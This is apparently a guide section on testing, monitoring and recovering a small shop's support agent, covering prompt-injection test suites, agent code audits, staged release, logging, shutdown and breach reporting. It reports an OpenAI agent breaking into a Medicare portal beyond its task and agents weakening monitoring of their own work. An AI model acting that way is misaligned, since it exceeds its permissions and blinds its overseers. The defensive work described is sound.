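A team that can run Python programs can use AgentDojo instead of writing every test itself. AgentDojo simulates office work, travel, Slack and banking in the computer's memory, so it needs no real accounts. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that it has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. CAISI offers a free version, AgentDojo-Inspect, which fixes several bugs and adds tests, including one for phishing emails.

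AgentDojo's tasks are simpler than much real work. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. AgentDojo's simulated documents also contain few legitimate instructions, so a defence can score well by ignoring every instruction from outside. *AgentDyn* introduces a test suite that avoids both weaknesses. In tests of the filters PIGuard and ProtectAI on this suite, the share of tasks the agent completed fell almost to zero.

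| Suite | What it offers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 97 tasks, with an average of 3.5 steps | Long tasks, changes of plan and most honest outside instructions |
| AgentDyn | 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, with an average of 7.1 steps | Attacks adapted to each defence, unless the tester adds them |
| MetaPI | Adaptive attacks built on existing tests of agents' usefulness | Attacks hidden in images; some steps also rely on a model's judgement |

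For broader coverage, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) provides 50 simulated environments, and AutoDojo, discussed earlier, adds adaptive attacks to AgentDojo. None of these suites contains the shop's own refund program, keys or connectors, so they can help the shop choose a model or a filter but can't show whether the shop's own boundaries work.

A published attack success rate of 0% can also mislead. In MetaPI's version of AppWorld, a set of everyday digital tasks, attacks succeeded 50% of the time against an undefended agent and 0% against CaMeL. But CaMeL completed only 33.7% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 82.5% for the undefended agent. Wang and colleagues note that problems in delivering the attacks also affected CaMeL's results, and an attack that never reaches the agent doesn't test its defences.

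Whether a model follows hostile text also depends on where the text appears. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with identical hostile text placed in either a tool's results or its description. Gemini 3 Flash followed the text 8.8% of the time when it was in the results and 74.6% when it was in the description. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, at 54.9% for results and 6.8% for descriptions. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the model that was safer with the text in one location was less safe with it in the other.

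For most of the models, testing only tool results underestimated the danger slightly. The median underestimate was 1.4 percentage points, and two models accounted for much of the 9.1-point average. But the shop can't know in advance whether its model is one of the exceptions, so it should test hostile text through every input in its threat model.

### Auditing the agent's own code

Hostile tickets may never touch a flaw deep in the harness. In November 2026, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, presented an automated method for finding such flaws before release. It works in three stages:

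1. **Map the agent.** The tool reads the code and configuration and draws a graph of the components and the connections between them. It marks suspected weaknesses, using public vulnerability records and its own scan of the code, along with the agent's existing safeguards.
2. **Find paths.** It traces routes from anything an outsider might control to a serious operation, such as running a command. A language model then writes a test input for each route.
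3. **Try them.** It runs the agent with its safeguards on, in a realistic task of up to five turns, and checks whether a security violation actually happens. Human experts review the findings.

The researchers audited five popular coding agents: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. They found 70 possible paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, with at least six in each agent. Twelve have received CVE numbers, the public reference numbers for known vulnerabilities. Audits took an average of about 40 minutes on a powerful server.

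One of the flaws was in Aider's tool for fetching web pages. A project's documentation could supply an address inside the cloud network where the agent was running, and if the user approved, Aider would request it without checking the destination. A sandbox that blocked internal addresses would have stopped the request. In the researchers' test, the task also asked Aider to fetch the address, so the test doesn't show that planted text alone would be enough.

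In a test for false alarms, AgentLens found 15 of the 20 known flaws in a version of OpenClaw and raised no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the model inside AgentLens, found at most two on its own. Agent Audit, which reads code without running the agent, confirmed three flaws in Aider, compared with eight for AgentLens, and produced many false alarms. In Langflow, another agent, Agent Audit flagged dummy keys in test files and found no real vulnerabilities.

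The absence of false alarms is believable, since the tool reports a flaw only after triggering it. The number of missed flaws is less certain, because nobody knows how many the five agents contain, and the model may have seen some of OpenClaw's published flaws in training. All five were coding agents, so the method may work less well on a support agent.

The method requires the agent's source code, so it can't be used on most supplier-run platforms. A small firm is more likely to benefit from asking its supplier whether anyone has run such an audit, and from checking the CVE records for its agent before each release.

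### Releasing in stages

An agent that passes the tests may still do its job badly. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, advises organisations to test how accurately an agent carries out whole tasks, as well as its basic safety, before deployment. The shop can gather evidence of accuracy in stages, giving the agent more autonomy at each one. The numbers below are examples, and each organisation has to choose its own.

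| Stage | What the agent does | Move forward when | Move back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Handles made-up tickets with test accounts | Every boundary, revocation and stop test passes | – |
| Shadow running | Reads real tickets and records what it would do, while staff answer them as usual | Staff would accept 95% of 800 proposed replies | Staff would reject more than one reply in ten in any week |
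| Drafts only | Prepares replies and refunds for staff to check and send | 300 refund proposals in a row are correct | Staff correct more than one draft in ten in any week |
| Limited action | Answers delivery questions and makes up to two refunds of £20 a day, in office hours | Four weeks pass without a wrong refund | The agent makes a wrong refund |

If a boundary fails at any stage, the agent goes back to test data. In the limited stage, the agent can refund at most £40 a day, a tenth of the full limit in the threat model.

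Shadow running uses real customers' details, so the agent needs read-only keys and must be able to send its output only to a log for staff. The customer never receives the agent's reply, so the shop can't see how the conversation would have continued.

The 3/n rule suits these stages better than it suits attacks, because honest customers don't adapt their tickets to the agent's weaknesses. At 80 tickets and about six refunds a day, ten working days of shadow running produce 800 tickets but only 60 refunds. If all 60 proposed refunds were right, the true error rate could still be 5%. Reducing that bound to 1% takes 300 correct refunds:

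`300 ÷ 6 = 50 working days`

This is why the drafts stage lasts longest. A shop in a hurry could keep refunds as drafts but let the agent start answering delivery questions on its own sooner, because it sees far more of them.

The shop should write down the conditions for moving between stages before the first one begins. After months of work, the support manager may be tempted to explain away a bad week, so the bookkeeper should have to agree to each move forward. Either of them can move the agent back. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend reducing an agent's access when continuous evaluation reveals failures. OpenAI also recommends checking before each expansion that monitoring and recovery still cover what the agent can do. Before giving an agent broad autonomy, it advises practising the response to a compromised tool and to an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

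Staff need to be able to return the agent to an earlier stage quickly. At the shop, this might mean replacing the agent's refund key with a read-only one, and staff should practise doing so. The shop should also save each working combination of model version, instructions and tool settings so that it can restore them together. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the shop can move the agent back a stage instead.

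### What requires retesting

A test result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. The shop can keep the test scripts and rerun them when the system changes.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or a different model | All scripted tests, hostile tickets through every input, and a short shadow run |
| New standing instructions, or memory turned on | Combination tests, hostile tickets and ordinary tickets |
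| New tool, connector update or changed arguments | Tests of that tool and every combination that includes it |
| New key or wider permissions | Boundary and revocation tests |
| Changes to the harness, sandbox or network | All scripted tests, including the stop control |
| New input, or new people who can write to an existing one | Hostile text through that input |
| Higher cap, longer hours or a different approver | Tests of the affected boundary, and the maximum completed effect |
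| Incident or near miss | Everything it affected, plus a new test that reproduces it |

A new model version may be no better than the old one at resisting injection, as the competition results from CAISI showed. It may also use the tools differently, for example by retrying a refused refund several times, which could expose a fault in the refund program that the old model never triggered. It is easy to approve a new version without checking for these problems, because it usually does the job better.

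Suppliers sometimes change a model without changing its name. The shop should choose a fixed version where the supplier offers one, and run the same 20 test tickets every week. If a change made the agent fail 15% of such tickets, a weekly run would show at least one failure about 96% of the time:

`1 − 0.85^20 ≈ 96%`

If the failure rate rose only to 2%, a single run would catch it about a third of the time. The weekly run is good for detecting large changes quickly, but the shop still needs to run the full set of tests whenever it knows something has changed.

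## Monitoring, shutdown and recovery

Once the shop's agent handles real tickets, staff need records of what it has done and a way to stop it that they have practised. Nobody in a twelve-person shop can watch the agent all day, so the daily checks have to be automatic or take only a few minutes.

### What to record for each action

OpenAI lists the minimum information to collect about an agent's actions. For a refund at the shop, an entry that follows the list might look like this.

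| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Who or what started the task | Ticket 8123, from a customer |
| Agent | Support agent, settings version 7 |
| Tool and request | `refund`, one dinner plate |
| Destination | Payment service, the card that paid for order 4417 |
| Rule or approval | Allowed: £35 on this order, fourth refund in 24 hours |
| What changed | £35 returned, with the payment service's reference number |

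The ticket number identifies which ticket led to a refund. The payment service's own log doesn't include this information, a gap found during threat modelling.

The refund program should log each request before it contacts the payment service, and add the result afterwards. If the program crashes in between, staff can see from the unfinished entry that they need to check whether the money went out. The program should also log refused requests, so that staff can tell failed attempts from successful ones.

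Each morning, the bookkeeper can compare the payment service's list of refunds with the refund program's log. A refund that appears only in the payment service's list was made outside the program, perhaps by a colleague or by someone with a stolen key. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend looking for differences between what an agent says it intends to do and what it does. At the shop, a script could list any reply that tells a customer about a refund missing from the payment service's records.

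### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and can write to every file on a company's devices. A malicious insider tells it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. Agents given routine instructions have also weakened the monitoring of their own work, so logs need protection even when nobody is attacking.

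The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs. The ban should cover adding entries, because an agent could otherwise hide the record of a real action among thousands of false entries. The shop's refund and reply programs should write the entries through an account the agent can't access, and send a copy to storage elsewhere. Many storage services can prevent anyone from changing or deleting a file for a fixed period.

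The shop also needs to limit the personal data in its log. OpenAI advises keeping the references and decisions that explain an action, and minimising the content. For example, the shop can record a ticket number instead of the customer's message. Ticket numbers still count as personal data, because the shop can link them to people, but a thief who took only the log would learn much less.

Staff sometimes need the full conversation to understand a mistake. The shop can store conversations separately, let only two people open them, and delete them after 30 days. If the shop uses a model to search them, that model should have no tools, because it will read the same hostile tickets as the agent.

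### Alerts that one person can maintain

An ordinary script can check the logs every few minutes and send alerts to two people's phones. It should run where the agent can't change it. The shop might start with five alerts.

| Alert | When it goes off | What happens automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual volume | More than 120 replies in a day | The agent pauses |
| New destination | The mail service sends a reply to anyone except the ticket's sender | The agent pauses |
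| Spending | The model costs more than £6 in a day | Nothing until the £10 limit |
| Denied calls | Programs refuse three requests in an hour | Refunds go to staff |
| Silence | Tickets are waiting, but the log has had no entries for an hour | The agent pauses |

The silence alert is needed because a broken log looks much like the log of a quiet day. The automatic pauses matter at night, when the message may go unread for hours. OpenAI advises limiting automatic responses to narrow actions that people have approved in advance, and a pause qualifies. An attacker could trigger a pause on purpose, but staff would then answer the tickets themselves.

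The helpdesk's past ticket counts can help set the volume limit. If the shop chooses a number that it exceeded on only two or three working days last year, the alert should go off wrongly on about one day in a hundred. If all five alerts are that reliable, the manager can expect:

`5 × 1/100 = 1 false alarm in 20 working days`

That is about one a month, few enough to investigate them all. If one alert causes most of the false alarms, the manager should adjust it before people learn to ignore it.

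These alerts won't catch an agent that gives wrong answers at a normal pace, so someone should also read ten random replies a week. If a tenth of all replies were wrong, a weekly sample would include at least one wrong reply about 65% of the time.

### Limits on run time and cost

A hard limit works even if nobody responds to an alert. The agencies recommend rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks. The shop might allow 20 steps and five minutes for each ticket, and £10 a day for the model. The harness has to enforce the step and time limits, because a model may not detect that it is stuck in a loop.

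Limiting steps saves more money than it might seem to, because the harness resends the context at every step. If each step adds `t` tokens, the total the model reads in `n` steps is:

`t × n(n + 1) ÷ 2`

This comes to 210 × `t` for 20 steps and 20,100 × `t` for 200 steps, so the model processes about 96 times as much text in a loop that runs ten times as long. Many suppliers charge less for repeated text, but a long loop still costs much more per step than a short one.

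The daily limit catches problems that the step limit misses, such as an agent that keeps starting new tasks. On some services, reaching the spending limit only triggers a warning, so the £1 test described earlier is worth repeating after any change of service plan. When the agent reaches a limit, it should stop and leave the ticket for staff.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government didn't learn of it until September. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that OpenAI's research team had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicines. The agent tried various ways to get the data, gained access to a Medicare statistics portal, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

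The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information or deleted anything.

Information Age's timeline, which uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament, shows where the time went.

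| Delay | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record of it by 12 August | Up to 54 days | An alert while the agent was working |
| From that record to OpenAI's email on 10 September | 29 days | A short first notice, with details later |
| From the email to the first time anyone read it | Almost 36 hours | A phone call, or an inbox that someone watched |
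| From that reading to confirmation of the flaw on 15 September | 4 days, including a weekend | Staff on call to check such reports |

OpenAI found the breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It evidently had records of the agent's actions but didn't recognise the problem for weeks. Coker quotes a researcher at a security company who concludes that other organisations won't see such behaviour either unless they have dedicated monitoring. The shop's task is much easier because its agent has only four tools and handles 80 tickets a day.

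According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI also apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day.

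The known damage was small, but the delay could have made it much worse. Services Australia, which runs the portal, couldn't fix a flaw it didn't know about, so anyone else who found it during those 12 weeks could have used it. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider compulsory deadlines for AI safety reports.

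Forlini (2026) reports other late discoveries in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, including two that it rated critical and had not discovered or disclosed for months.

The shop can use the case to decide how long to keep its log. With a 30-day log, an organisation that noticed a problem after 54 days would have no record of it. The shop could keep the short entries for a year, since they contain little personal data, and still delete full conversations after 30 days. It should also publish an address for security reports and have two people check it.

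### Stopping the agent and revoking its access

Stopping the agent and revoking its access are separate acts, and neither is enough alone.

| What staff do | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| Stop the agent only | Someone with a copy of its payment key makes refunds |
| Cancel the payment key only | The agent keeps sending replies |
| Do both | Work already handed to another service continues, such as a queued email |

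Staff should normally stop the agent first, because this takes one action and ends its current work. If they think someone has stolen a key, they should cancel that key first, since the thief could still use it after the agent stops. They also need to cancel scheduled restarts and queued tasks.

OpenAI advises revoking the narrowest authority affected, so that useful work can continue. This suits a company whose staff can quickly identify that authority. The shop's agent has only a few keys, and working out which are safe could take longer than replacing them all, so the shop should cancel every one. Staff should disable the agent's accounts rather than delete them, because deleting an account may also delete its history.

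### An incident from start to finish

Suppose a customer writes at 10:20 on a Tuesday to ask why the shop's reply contains someone else's address. Since an update on Monday evening, the harness has not been giving each ticket a fresh context. No alert went off because the agent sent a normal number of replies, each to the right person.

1. **Stop.** The support manager reads the reply, sees that the customer is right and stops the agent at 10:25. The manager then turns off its scheduled restart and cancels the replies still in their ten-minute hold.
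2. **Revoke.** The bookkeeper cancels the agent's keys at each service and checks that a harmless request with each old key fails.
3. **Contain.** The staff block the new version of the harness and check whether the website's coding agent uses it too. They save the logs and settings before anyone resets the machine, because deleting a disposable workspace also destroys evidence.
4. **Check what left.** The mail service lists 40 replies since the update. Two people read them all and find three that contain another customer's details.
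5. **Restore.** The shop returns to the last working version, issues new keys and repeats the test with two made-up customers. The agent restarts in the drafts stage.
6. **Learn.** The staff write down what happened and change whatever let it happen.

In the fourth step, the staff should rely on the mail service's records rather than the agent's own account. If those records are incomplete, the shop should assume that every reply it can't check exposed someone's details.

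For the last step, the agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a method for finding the causes of an incident across the whole system. The shop would ask why each control failed to prevent the leak. The update went live without the tests because the harness installed it automatically, so the shop turns off automatic updates. The alerts missed the leak because they didn't check the content of the replies, so the shop could repeat its nonsense-word test on the live system each morning, with two made-up tickets, and pause the agent if the test fails.

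OpenAI advises writing down in advance what must happen before an agent can resume work. Otherwise, with 80 tickets arriving every day, staff may be tempted to restart the agent before they understand what went wrong.

### Backups the agent can't reach

The shop should keep its backups with a different service, under an account that neither the agent nor the agent's computer can log in to. This helps avoid a deletion like the one at PocketOS, where one request affected both the live data and the backups. A folder that syncs automatically isn't enough, because it also copies deletions.

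The shop needs several older backups as well as the latest one. If the agent wrongly changed a few prices each day for three weeks, last night's backup would contain most of the errors. Daily backups kept for a month and monthly backups kept for a year would let staff restore the prices from before the errors began.

The time between backups determines how much recent work the shop could lose. It takes £50,000 a month, so with a backup every night it might lose the records of a day's orders:

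`£50,000 ÷ 30 ≈ £1,700`

Restoring the whole database would erase correct changes made since the backup, so after a small error it is usually better to restore only the affected records. If orders are lost, the payment service's records can help staff reconstruct them. The backup should include the agent's instructions, tool settings and refund policy. Someone should restore a few records every few months as a test, because a backup can fail unnoticed for a long time.

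### Cleaning stored memory

Replacing keys and restoring the database doesn't remove a false note from an agent's memory. The shop has turned memory off, but suppose the invoice firm finds that its agent saved a stranger's bank details as a supplier's. The firm should stop the agent from saving anything more, copy the memory as evidence, and then find the message the note came from.

Staff should delete every note that came from that message, including any summary the agent later wrote from those notes. This is practical only if the harness saved the source of each note. Otherwise the firm can restore a copy of the memory from before the message arrived, or delete everything. For a small organisation, deleting everything is often the best choice because nobody has to guess which notes are safe, though the agent may have to relearn details such as a supplier's preference for email.

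The agent shouldn't do the cleaning, because it would read the false note while deciding what to delete. Staff should also check every other place listed in the threat model that the agent both writes to and reads, as well as the agent's own instruction files. They can then repeat the request that went wrong, using a test payment account, and confirm that the old bank details come back.

### Who to tell, and how soon

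The reporting duty most likely to apply to a small organisation in Europe comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The UK has its own version with the same deadline. The duties under both laws, and some others to check, are as follows.

| Whom to tell | When |
|---|---|
| The data protection regulator | Within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk |
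| The people affected | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
| Another organisation whose data the firm handles | Without undue delay |
| The payment service and insurer | As their contracts require |
| The owner of an outside system the agent has entered | At once, even if no law sets a deadline |

The 72 hours include nights and weekends. The shop confirmed its leak at 10:25 on Tuesday, so it has until 10:25 on Friday. Sending a name and address to even one stranger could endanger someone who is hiding from a former partner. The shop can't know whether any of its customers are in that position, so it should report the leak and tell all three people. The GDPR requires an organisation to keep a record of a breach even if it decides that it doesn't need to report it.

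The first report can be short. According to the law firm White & Case (2026), companies usually send a general notice first and a fuller report after investigating. The shop can state what happened, roughly how many people were affected, what it has done and what it still doesn't know. If OpenAI had faced a similar deadline after the Medicare breach, its first notice would have been due by 15 August at the latest. The GDPR wouldn't have set a deadline, though, because it covers only personal data.

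The European Commission has proposed extending the EU deadline from 72 to 96 hours and concentrating on higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* says the proposal would also create a single place to report cyber and data incidents. As of 20 August 2026, the proposal was still awaiting a committee decision and the 72-hour rule remained binding, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. A change in EU law wouldn't alter the UK's deadline.

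Other countries have different rules, so the incident plan should name the regulator for each country where the organisation has customers, with a link to its reporting form.

### A one-hour drill

The shop has already tested its stop control and its keys separately. A drill shows whether staff can use them together, under pressure and in the right order. The first drill can be based on the leaked address, using test accounts and made-up customers.

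Before the drill, the support manager hides one customer's address in a test reply to another customer. The bookkeeper leads the response with a colleague who has never stopped the agent, and the manager only watches.

| Minutes | Task | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Read the customer's complaint and decide who does what | Both people can find the incident plan |
| 5–15 | Stop the agent and cancel waiting replies | No new log entries appear |
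| 15–25 | Cancel the test keys | A saved copy of each key fails |
| 25–40 | Use the mail records to find what left | They find the planted address and nothing else |
| 40–50 | Restore one deleted test order | The order matches the original |
| 50–60 | Draft the first notice to the regulator | It separates known facts from open questions |

The manager should note how long each task takes and where people get stuck. For example, if the only person with the backup password is on holiday, the shop needs a second person who can use it. If a task runs over time, the team should move on and finish it afterwards, so that they get some practice at every stage.

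The shop could repeat the drill every six months, when it reviews the threat model. The next drill could start instead with a notice that the supplier of the helpdesk connector has had a break-in. The team would then have to work out which keys passed through the connector and how to answer customers without it.
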